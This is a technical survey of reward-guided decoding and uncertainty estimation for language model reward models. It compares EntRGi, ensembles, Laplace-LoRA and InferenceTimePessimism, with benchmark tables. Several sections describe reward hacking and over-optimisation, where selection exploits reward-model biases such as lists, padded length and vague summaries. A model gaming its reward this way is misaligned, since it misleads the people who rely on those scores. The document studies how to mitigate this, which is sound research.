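| No guidance (best-of-4) | 2.99, 4.15 | 1.65, 3.91 | 5.11, 4.02 |
| Averaged embeddings | 3.95, 4.22 | 2.30, 3.97 | 5.45, 4.02 |
| APS | 3.62, 4.22 | 1.87, 3.93 | 5.11, 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91, 4.25 | 2.44, 3.98 | 5.70, 4.04 |

EntRGi earned clearly more reward than APS on two benchmarks, but its advantage over averaged embeddings is doubtful. The average reward of the four responses was 2.20 against 2.23, 0.02 against 0.13, and 3.41 against 3.29. These differences are all within the error margins, and the judge's ratings differed by at most 0.03. The paper also reports a relative improvement of about 33% over APS, but this percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary.

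At a temperature of 0.1, the highest reward on RewardBench 2 was 2.19 for averaging, 2.95 for APS and 3.07 for EntRGi, but averaging and EntRGi had the same mean reward over the four responses, 1.62. A likely explanation is that low-temperature sampling produces four similar responses, while the random tokens that APS and EntRGi put into the gradient make the responses differ, which raises the highest reward. EntRGi roughly matched the better of the two older methods at each temperature, which is useful if the developer doesn't know in advance which will do better.

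The paper also reports tests on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that shares only half of its vocabulary with the reward models. The decoder gave the unmatched tokens a zero embedding. EntRGi still had the highest best-of-four reward on every benchmark, but for these runs the paper gives only scores from the reward model that guided the decoding.

Guidance was also slower than the unguided baseline. With a small reward model, EntRGi generated 0.16 samples per second and best-of-4 generated 0.31, so best-of-8 would have been a fairer comparison. On the 32 prompts of the speed test, the highest unguided reward rose from 1.51 with two responses to 1.89 with four. If the scores are roughly normal, eight responses would reach about 2.21, compared with 2.16 for EntRGi. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, the same calculation gives 2.83 for eight responses, compared with 2.80 for EntRGi.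 By this rough estimate, guidance produced no better responses than extra sampling would have.

### Other weightings and more steps

Two alternative formulas for h were used to test whether entropy is the right signal. One reversed the rule, using real tokens where the base model was confident. The other set h in proportion to the distance between the sampled and averaged embeddings. On RewardBench 2, the mean reward was 1.79 for the reversed rule and 1.99 for the distance rule, compared with 1.80 for APS and 2.20 for EntRGi.

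Both alternatives use more of the sampled token than EntRGi does at most entropies, and plain averaging, which uses none of it, scored 2.23. The ranking may therefore reflect how much each method averages overall rather than where it averages. Testing a constant h of 0.3, for example, would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison includes only the constants 0 and 1. Enlarging the reward model made more difference than the choice of weighting. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised EntRGi's average judge rating from 4.04 to 4.12, while its lead over APS was 0.04 at both sizes.

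The paper also varied the number of gradient updates per token. Averaging its raw scores over three reward models gives the following highest rewards and judge ratings:

| Updates | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.05, 4.28 | 4.31, 3.96 | 7.55, 4.08 |
| 2 | 6.22, 4.27 | 4.44, 3.96 | 7.68, 4.11 |
| 3 | 6.52, 4.26 | 4.66, 4.02 | 7.89, 4.08 |
| 4 | 6.66, 4.30 | 4.82, 3.96 | 8.05, 4.12 |
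| 5 | 6.79, 4.31 | 4.61, 3.96 | 7.94, 4.03 |

The paper reports that the judge's ratings collapse beyond four updates and interprets this as over-optimisation. In these averages the ratings drop only slightly, and only on RM-Bench, where the reward also fell, as it did in the ARGS sweep. The clearest sign of reward hacking is on JudgeBench between three and four updates, where the reward rose by 0.15 and the rating fell by 0.06, but even that is about the size of the error margins. Five updates may be too few to reproduce the failure Tae and colleagues saw, because the base model makes a new prediction after every token.

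### Learning when to guide

TESS 2 and EntRGi both guide equally hard from the first step to the last. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, use reinforcement learning to find a strength that changes over time. They apply it to classifier-free guidance, which needs no reward model during decoding. The base model, here LLaDA, makes each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and the decoder computes

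logits = logits without prompt + (1 + γ) × (logits with prompt − logits without prompt)

At γ = 0 this is the ordinary prediction, and a larger γ strengthens the effect of the prompt. Zhou and Van de Cruys use a reward only to train the schedule.

Zhou and Van de Cruys use PPO to train a small network that picks the guidance strength γ from 13 values between 0 and 3 at 30 points during a 60-step generation. Its inputs include the share of tokens still masked, progress on the task and the base model's confidence. The reward is computed on the finished text and combines task success, fluency and, for some tasks, preserved meaning. They then average many of the network's choices into one fixed curve per task, so the strength still varies during generation but no longer depends on the prompt.

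They tested the curves on writing a sentence that contains ten given words, compressing a sentence to 40–80% of its length, and reversing the sentiment of a review. The table gives task success, then perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under GPT-2. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Schedule | Keywords | Length | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
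| Best constant γ | 71.4%, 61.3 | 76.0%, 301.9 | 99.0%, 184.7 | 32.8%, 137.2 |
| Rising cosine curve | 70.6%, 66.7 | 87.2%, 378.9 | 98.2%, 339.4 | 38.2%, 326.2 |
| Falling cosine curve | 68.0%, 88.3 | 63.2%, 398.9 | 98.6%, 150.8 | 26.0%, 95.4 |
| Learned curve | 74.6%, 56.2 | 92.8%, 205.6 | 99.4%, 145.2 | 40.2%, 110.1 |

The gain on length is far too large to be chance on 500 test prompts, and fluency also improved. For keywords and length, the learned curve rises during the first half of generation and then falls, while for sentiment it starts high and declines. The shape alone can't explain the results, because the falling cosine curve did worst at turning negative reviews positive.

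Perplexity was part of the training reward, though, and it is an imperfect measure of fluency. When Tae and colleagues ran their model for more than 500 diffusion steps with the guidance unchanged, its output became repetitive, and perplexity improved while the AlpacaEval score fell. An independent judge would make the fluency figures more convincing.

A single curve per task also leaves out differences between prompts. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) took partly written LLaDA responses, finished them with and without guidance, and compared the success rates. Each of their 13 tasks included prompts that needed guidance and prompts that succeeded without it, failed either way or did worse with it. Where guidance helped, most of the benefit came early. The point at which guidance became unnecessary varied more within a family of similar tasks than between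 families.

Zhou and colleagues turned guidance off at a point chosen separately for each prompt. Among prompts for which they found such a point before the end of decoding, success on all 13 tasks stayed within a margin they had fixed in advance. Finding the point takes many trial completions per prompt, so this is a way to study guidance rather than a practical decoding rule. The benefit of a reward model's gradient may also change differently over time.

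### Overshooting with a perfect reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that guidance can over-optimise even when the reward is exactly right. They study diffusion models with continuous outputs, such as images. The target is again the reward-tilted distribution. To reach it from a half-finished sample, the decoder should follow the gradient of

log( average of exp(w × reward) over all the ways the sample could finish )

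This average is intractable, as it was for the token rule, so the decoder averages over a few sampled endings, often just one. With only one, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the decoder follows w times the gradient of that ending's reward.

A one-dimensional example shows the error. Let the reward of a finished value y be −(y − a)², so that a is the best value, and suppose the possible endings are normally distributed with mean m and variance s². Apart from terms that don't depend on m, the exact quantity is

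−w(m − a)² / (1 + 2ws²)

while the single-ending version is, on average, −w(m − a)². Its gradient is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2ws². The exact average gives most weight to endings that are already near a, and those need little correction. A single typical ending carries no information about them. The error is largest early on, when s² is large, and disappears as the sample nears completion.

Dandapanthula and Boffi work out what this does to the final output when the base model's distribution is normal. With a variance of 1, their formulas give:

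| w | Shift of the mean towards a, exact | Shift with one ending | Variance, exact | Variance with one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

At w = 2, the output overshoots the best value and loses nearly all its variety. A smaller constant weight doesn't solve this, since using w = 0.44 where the target calls for w = 1 gives the right mean but a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33. Drawing more endings helps very slowly, because the distance between the outputs from k endings and from one ending grows no faster than the square root of log k.

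The proposed correction divides the weight by the factor that makes it too strong:

w at step t = w / (1 + 2w × remaining variance at step t)

Guidance starts weak and rises to full strength at the end, and the correction needs no extra computation. The correction is exact for a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. For a real model, the developer has to tune the base model's spread as an additional parameter. In tests with the image generator FLUX.1 using a reward for blue pixels, ordinary guidance produced a flat blue picture without the artist named in the prompt, while the corrected version kept the artist and still produced a very blue image. Dandapanthula and Boffi judge that the correction worked at least as well as sampling eight endings, although they support this mainly with example images.

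Damping does not help the decoder choose between separate clusters of outputs. Suppose the base model produces two distant clusters equally often, and the reward is constant within each cluster but higher in one. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so guidance from any finite number of endings picks the better cluster only half the time. Running guidance four times and keeping the highest-scoring result raises this to 94%. That is too often if w times the reward difference is 1, because the reward-tilted distribution would then pick the better cluster only 73% of the time.

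TESS 2 and EntRGi also compute each gradient from a single input rather than an average over possible endings, so the same error may contribute to over-optimisation in text. The proofs and experiments don't cover text, where the size of the effect could be quite different.

Better estimates of reward uncertainty would not remove this cause of overshoot. In the one-dimensional example the reward has no error, so a correct uncertainty estimate would be zero and the pessimistic score would equal the reward. The overshoot comes from s², the variance among the possible endings, and perfect reward models would all assign the same score to any given ending. Damping can't correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates dashes, a decoder that samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution will still write too many of them.

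## Measuring a reward model's doubt with ensembles and Bayesian methods

We can estimate how wrong a reward score may be by training several reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds and comparing their scores. The models give similar scores where the data determine the score, but elsewhere their scores differ because they depend on each model's random starting weights and the order of its training examples. The spread of the scores estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part of reward uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data.

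Averaging the ensemble's scores helps even if the decoder ignores their spread. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, the best-scoring of 100 responses had a true reward about 1.8 above the mean. Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises that true reward to about 2.3 above the mean. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to about 2.0.

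### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

The three rules can each pick a different response. Here five reward models score three responses, and λ is 0.5.

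| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The mean picks A, the lowest score picks B, and the variance penalty picks C. If the fifth reward model is wrong about A, the other two rules reject a good response. If the fifth is the only one to detect a real fault, the mean picks a bad response. A single reward model that scores far too high can also distort the mean. A response with scores of 14, 0, 0, 0 and 0 has a mean of 2.8, which beats B and C even though four of the five models rate it below both.

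Using the lowest score leaves no setting to tune, but the rule becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in the table by ten multiplies the variances by a hundred, and the variance rule then picks B instead of C. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores.

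### Removing arbitrary offsets

The overall level of a reward model's scores on each prompt is arbitrary. This is harmless with one model, but two models can have different levels for the same prompt, so their scores aren't comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum and median across models meaningless.

Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 1.8. The lowest scores are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so the worst-case rule picks B. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores become 2.0 and 1.5, both from the first model, and the rule picks A. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also switches from B to A. The mean picks B both times.

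Eisenstein and colleagues fix this in training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pulls the scores on every prompt towards an average of zero. In best-of-N, a decoder could get a similar result by subtracting each reward model's average score over the N candidates from that model's scores.

### Best-of-12,500 with a gold reward model

To test the three rules, Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. A 1.4-billion-parameter base model generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which was labeled better. In one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate or more. They then trained five small reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which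 changed the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the examples.

The decoder chose among up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a KL divergence of about 8.4. Few developers would draw so many samples, but strong selection like this reveals over-optimisation. The main results are for reward models with 44 million parameters:

| Labels | Gain in final gold score over a single reward model | Over-optimisation |
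|---|---|---|
| Clean | up to about 30% | none with any of the three rules |
| 25% flipped | up to about 75% | with the mean only |

The percentages depend on the gold score's zero point, so the second column of results is the better evidence. With noisy labels, averaging five reward models was not enough, and the decoder had to account for their disagreement.

The settings needed little tuning. Four reward models did noticeably better than three, but a fifth usually added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles also helped at every reward model size and amount of training data tested, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

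When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model on the mean score of five reward models, using noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. Optimising the mean had moved the text towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. In these runs, the penalty reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL divergence penalty.

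### When pretraining differs

All five of Coste and colleagues' reward models started from the same pretrained network, so they could share any errors that came from it. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on human preference labels, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

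The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out preference pairs, varying by about a percentage point or less. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. When one reward model picked a response, the others usually scored it lower, and those from a different pretraining run scored it lowest. Reward models that share a pretraining run therefore overrate some of the same responses, and their agreement makes the score look more reliable than it is.

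For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models gave these win rates over the unguided base model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining, mean score | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the errors of the reward models being tested. PaLM 2, a language model without that training, served as a second judge and confirmed the advantage of different pretraining for summaries. For dialogue, it rated both kinds of ensemble above single reward models, with no significant difference between the two kinds.

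The rule for combining scores made little difference in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. This may be because selection was much weaker. They used at most 64 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the base model, and a decoder that stays near the base model produces fewer responses that only one reward model overrates.

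Pretraining five networks is far too expensive for most developers. An ensemble of open models from several organisations might be similarly diverse, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test one.

### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles of reward models with different pretraining left some faults uncorrected. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against their ensembles and looked for exaggerated patterns in the outputs. In dialogue, about half the answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Training against individual members of the ensemble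 produced the same patterns.

These results come from training, but selecting among samples can exploit the same biases. If a base model used lists in 8% of its answers, 32 samples would include at least one list 93% of the time. A decoder whose reward models all favoured lists would nearly always have a list to choose.

An example shows why disagreement doesn't prevent this. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each list item in a response. With t items, the mean bonus is t, the lowest is 0.8t, and the mean minus one standard deviation is about 0.86t. The disagreement grows with t, but all three scores still rise without limit. A variance penalty eventually lowers the score, because the variance grows with t². But with λ = 0.5 the bonus is t − 0.01t², which doesn't peak until 50 items, too late to help.

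Eisenstein and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suggest measuring the distance from the preference data explicitly. One way is to train a small network to predict features of familiar responses and use its error as a signal of that distance.

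Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion because their gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. If it favoured lists, small reward models that learned this preference from its labels would have counted as correct. A bias that comes from human annotators, or from the form of the training data, can't show up as an error in such an experiment. Their result is good evidence that ensembles correct errors from noisy labels and limited data, but it provides little evidence about biases in the judge.

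### Cheaper ensembles

Both papers date from 2023. Much of the later work tried to get the same benefit without storing and running five complete reward models. *UMM-RM*, a paper on combining specialised reward models, and other papers describe several ways to do this.

The ensemble that takes the least compute puts several small reward heads on one shared network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network and found less over-optimisation than with a single head, though it tested them in PPO training rather than decoding. But all the heads receive the same internal state. If the network represents a padded answer and a substantial one almost identically, the heads can't separate them, so their agreement doesn't show that the score is reliable.

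Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variety. The developer freezes the pretrained weights and, for each selected weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, so storing several sets takes little space. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarises the same line of work and adds that adapter ensembles did about as well as ensembles of full reward models in best-of-N sampling.

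A developer can also average the weights of several reward models into a single model. The averaged model runs as fast as one reward model and can be more reliable on unfamiliar text, but it returns only one score, so the decoder has no measure of disagreement to subtract from it.

### A variance from one reward model

Yang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model. Many settings of the adapter weights may fit the preference data almost equally well. If those settings give a response very different scores, its score is uncertain. The method, called Laplace-LoRA, approximates the whole range of plausible settings without training any more models:

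1. Assume before training that each adapter weight is probably small, following a normal distribution around zero. This is the prior.
2. Train the adapters on preference pairs as usual. The result θ̂ is the most probable setting given the data and the prior.
3. Measure the curvature of the loss at θ̂, which shows how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away. The Laplace approximation treats the plausible settings as a normal distribution centred on θ̂. Its covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the curvature, including the curvature from the prior.
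4. For a new response, compute the gradient g of its score with respect to the adapter weights, which shows how much the score would change if each weight moved slightly.
5. The variance of the score is gᵀΣg. Subtract a multiple of this variance, or of its square root, from the original score.

Suppose, for example, that a reward is one weight times a response's clarity plus another weight times its use of verse. The training data contain 100 pairs that differ by one unit of clarity but not in verse, and the reward model gives the clearer response a 73% chance of being preferred. Each pair adds 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.2 to the curvature for the clarity weight, and the prior adds 1, for a total of about 21, so the variance of that weight is 1/21, or about 0.05. Only the prior contributes to the curvature for the verse weight, so its variance is 1.

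The reward for a response with one unit of clarity and no verse then has a standard deviation of 0.22, and adding one unit of verse raises it to 1.02. The uncertainty is large because no comparison in the data tested the effect of verse. If 100 other pairs had trained the reward model to favour lists, the uncertainty about lists would be small, whether or not the annotators had good reason to prefer them. The method also covers only parameter values close to θ̂, whereas separately trained reward models can arrive at quite different solutions.

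### Best-of-N with the Laplace penalty

Yang and colleagues repeated the design of Coste and colleagues, with the same gold model and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They report the results as curves rather than numbers. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell at high N. Subtracting the uncertainty raised the gold score considerably. The penalty also grew with N, as expected if stronger selection favours responses that the training data don't cover. Penalising the variance worked about as well as penalising the standard deviation, and perhaps slightly better at lower N.

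An ensemble of several reward models clearly beat a single one, and applying the Laplace method to every member improved the result further. The combined method averages the members' scores and computes the uncertainty of that average from each member's own variance, ignoring how much the members disagree. With five members that each have a variance of 1, the standard deviation is 0.45 whether their scores are identical or far apart. A combined estimate would normally include this disagreement, so the published results may understate what the two methods could achieve together.

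The experiment used a single family of prompts and a reward model built on a network of only 70 million parameters. As with Coste and colleagues' ensembles, the gold model also supplied the training labels, so the test can't reveal biases that the reward model learned from those labels.

### When people disagree

More training data would shrink all the uncertainties described so far, but not aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from disagreement between people. If half of all readers rate a joke 4 and the other half rate it 0, collecting more ratings won't make them agree.

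Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built a reward head that predicts this spread. Their model, URM, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of several qualities that annotators rated, such as helpfulness and verbosity. For a rating R, the training loss is, apart from a constant,

log σ + (R − μ)² / (2σ²)

The loss penalizes prediction errors more when σ is small, but it also includes a penalty that grows with σ. The best σ² is the average squared difference between the ratings and the prediction. For the joke, that gives μ = 2 and σ = 2.

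Lou and colleagues also tried a second training method, in which the model draws a score from its predicted distribution and the loss is the squared difference between that score and the rating. This method ranked responses better, with 92.9% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 91.7% for the first method. But its average loss is (R − μ)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero, so training shrinks the predicted spread toward zero. They therefore used the first method in their studies of uncertainty.

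To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models with different seeds and took the largest gap between their scores. They used arithmetic problems as a stand-in for unfamiliar text. The gap was larger than usual on these problems, as it should be, but so was the predicted σ. So σ doesn't measure only human disagreement, because training doesn't control its value on text unlike the training data. Filtering out responses with a high value of either estimate made the remaining scores more accurate.

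In best-of-N, the win rate of Llama-3-8B against reference answers rose with the number of samples, whether one URM or the ensemble scored them. The scores were therefore useful for selection, but this result does not show that the uncertainty estimates improved it. PPO training provides better evidence for the estimates. Without a penalty for uncertain responses, the trained model beat the original in 60.2% of comparisons, and suitable penalties raised that figure substantially.

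Subtracting aleatoric uncertainty from the reward favours an answer that everyone finds acceptable over one that some people love and others dislike, so whether a decoder should do it is a choice about values. It may be sensible for medical advice, but it would make jokes and poems bland. Subtracting epistemic uncertainty is easier to justify, because it guards against errors that no reader wants.

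Ordinary preference labels also make it hard to distinguish equal rewards from noisy ones. If annotators split evenly between two responses, a standard reward model fits the labels by giving both responses the same score, but a model with noisy rewards can also fit them with a large σ. Ratings of individual responses, like those Lou and colleagues used, help to tell the two cases apart.

### Four estimators compared

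With so many methods available, which should a developer choose? *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of them under one procedure:

| Estimator | Source of the spread | Part of the network that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small reward heads | The heads only |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of rank-16 adapters | Adapters throughout the network |
| Dropout | 20 runs with random parts of the final state switched off | The language model |
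| Bayesian linear head | A Laplace approximation for one linear head | The head only |

In the comparison, each estimator was trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. The networks were Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters for the two methods that train only heads and up to 4 billion for the others. Some runs started from general-purpose Qwen3 models and others from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs.

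The Bayesian linear head had the highest overall score in most settings, but it fell behind the head ensemble on one dataset. The starting network and its size mattered more than the choice of estimator. Starting from a Skywork reward model raised both accuracy and the share of correct judgements made with confidence. The gain was largest for the estimators that train only a head, since these depend entirely on the starting network's internal states. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout. Most earlier studies of reward uncertainty had started from general-purpose models, so this evidence suggests they could have gained more from a better starting point than from a more elaborate estimator.

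All four were similarly well calibrated. For two representative models, the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates was below 0.1, and the corresponding error for the confidence bounds was below 0.01. The second error counts only bounds that are too narrow, so an estimator could reach zero by giving every response a very large uncertainty.

To penalise such vagueness, the overall score also counts confident judgements, meaning pairs for which the two responses' intervals don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect judgements, of which CT and CF respectively are confident, the score is

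CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

This score can favour the wrong estimator for cautious decoding. Suppose a reward model judges 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident in 400 of its correct judgements and 40 of its wrong ones. Its confident judgements are right 91% of the time, and its score is 0.37. If it reported no uncertainty, every judgement would count as confident and only 80% of them would be right, yet the score would rise to 0.40. The limits on calibration error that guided the choice of settings may exclude such extreme cases, but confidence still counts for a lot in the ranking.

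*RewardUQ* deliberately evaluates the uncertainty estimates themselves rather than their effect on generated text. RewardBench contains fixed pairs of responses, while best-of-N searches for the responses that a reward model overrates most. An estimator can therefore do well on RewardBench and still miss errors that best-of-N exposes, such as the shared preference for lists.

### Estimating uncertainty at every token

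Coste, Eisenstein, Yang, Lou and their colleagues all score finished responses, as does *RewardUQ*, and none of these studies applies uncertainty estimates to every candidate token. Some search methods that score unfinished reasoning come closer, because they estimate uncertainty after each step.

The computation needed to estimate uncertainty during decoding depends on the estimator. ARGS scores ten candidates per token, so an ensemble of five would need 50 evaluations per token, or 10,000 for a 200-token response. If each reward model stores its earlier computation, this processes about as many tokens as scoring ten finished responses with all five models. But the decoder has to score candidates in 200 sequential rounds, while it can score finished responses in one parallel batch. With one reward model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding. If all the extra time comes from scoring,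 running five reward models in turn would take about 5.5 times as long as greedy decoding.

A reward model like GenARM's, which scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, would cut this to five passes per token. Methods that change only the last layer need even less computation. For an internal state of 4,096 numbers, computing the variance with a Bayesian linear head takes about 17 million multiplications per candidate, well under 1% of the work of running a network with 8 billion parameters. Laplace-LoRA would need much more computation because it requires a gradient for every candidate.

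Even an uncertainty estimate that takes little compute would be hard to interpret on unfinished text. Because the usual training loss leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined, several reward models could give matching scores to every complete answer but very different scores to its first ten words. Subtracting this variation from the reward would penalise tokens for the way the reward models were trained, whether or not those tokens lead to bad answers. Training every member of the ensemble on prefixes, as Rashid and colleagues did with a single reward model, would make the variation easier to interpret, but it would multiply the compute needed for that training by the number of members.

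## Limiting how far selection may move from the base model

Estimating uncertainty takes extra models or calculations, and an ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceTimePessimism, a method that needs no uncertainty estimate for individual responses. It requires only that the reward model be fairly accurate on average over the base model's own responses, and it limits how much selection can raise the probability of a rare response.

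### Coverage and average error

Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the reward model's typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's responses. For any distribution π over responses, define

C(π) = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses y drawn from π

The coverage coefficient C(π) measures how well the base model's samples cover the responses that π favours, and a high value means poor coverage. If 5% of the base model's answers are good and π produces only those, in the same relative proportions, then each good answer is 20 times as likely under π as under the base model, and C(π) is 20.

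Coverage limits the damage that reward errors can do. The average error under π is the average, under the base model, of the error times π/π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

ε × √C(π)

If ε = 0.05 and the coverage coefficient is 20, selection can inflate the average proxy reward by at most 0.22, no matter which responses the reward model overrates.

Huang and colleagues compare a decoder with a comparator, a distribution π\* with a high true reward. The regret is the amount by which the comparator's average true reward exceeds the decoder's. They prove that any method that only samples from the base model and scores the samples will, in some cases, have a regret of at least a quarter of ε√C(π\*), so these methods cannot avoid the dependence on the coverage C(π\*).

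### What best-of-N can achieve

Best-of-N has a coverage coefficient of N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, when the base model spreads its probability thinly. With ε = 0.05, the bound on the average error is 0.11 at N = 10 and 0.35 at N = 100. At N = 1,000 it exceeds 1, so it no longer rules anything out. But a small N may produce no good response to choose. Apart from a constant factor, the regret of best-of-N is at most

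C(π\*) × log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

At the best N, the bound on best-of-N's regret is roughly (C(π\*) × ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. The ideal regret is ε√C(π\*). If the coverage coefficient C(π\*) is a small constant, making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate reduces the ideal regret by a factor of 1,000 but the best-of-N bound by a factor of only 100. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N actually performs this badly at every N.

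Best-of-N has a better guarantee under uniform coverage, which limits the largest ratio π\*(y)/π₀(y) as well as the average one. With N somewhat above that largest ratio, best-of-N matches the ideal rate up to a logarithmic factor. The largest and average ratios are both 20 in the example with 5% good answers, but they can differ greatly. For example, tilting normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s by exp(w × reward) gives a coverage coefficient of e^(w²s²), which is 2.7 when ws = 1, while the largest ratio has no limit.

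Once N is large, the bound grows with N regardless of coverage. Some cases match that growth, and in those cases adding more samples will eventually make the output worse.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

The usual penalty, the KL divergence, averages the logarithm of π/π₀, so it can stay low when a decoder moves a small amount of probability to a response the base model almost never writes. Suppose a decoder returns one response 10% of the time that the base model writes once in a million attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence is 1.06, slightly less than that of best-of-7. Its coverage coefficient, which averages π/π₀ without the logarithm, is about 10,000, compared with 3.8 for best-of-7.

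If the reward model overrates that response by 1 and is right about everything else, ε is only 0.001, but a tenth of the output is still bad, which is exactly as much as the bound ε√C allows.

Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is half of C(π) − 1. The decoder aims to maximise

average proxy reward under π − β × ½(C(π) − 1)

The solution reweights each response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cut-off t:

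π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − t)/β)

The cut-off is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It moves with the overall level of the rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes the weights in the same way as dividing β by ten.

### Linear and exponential weights

Suppose four candidates have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and β = 0.1. The four weights must average 1, so t = 0.55. The last column shows the exponential weights of soft best-of-N at the corresponding guidance strength, w = 1/β = 10.

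| Reward | Linear weight | Chance of selection, linear | Chance of selection, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 87.5% | 93.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |

With so few candidates, the linear and exponential rules behave much alike, but they differ sharply when a high score is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the linear rule makes the rare response 11 times as likely as under the base model and returns it 1.1% of the time. The exponential rule returns it 96% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63%.

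The linear rule avoids nearly all the harm if the high score is a mistake, but it is hardly better than no guidance if the rare response is the only correct answer. Lowering β to 0.001 would make the linear rule return the rare response every time, so β still determines how strongly the reward model influences selection.

### Sampling from the linear rule

InferenceTimePessimism works as follows:

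1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off t at which the N weights average 1.
3. Compute the largest weight any response could have, M = (1 − t)/β.
4. Draw responses from the base model one at a time, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by M.
5. Return the first response accepted.

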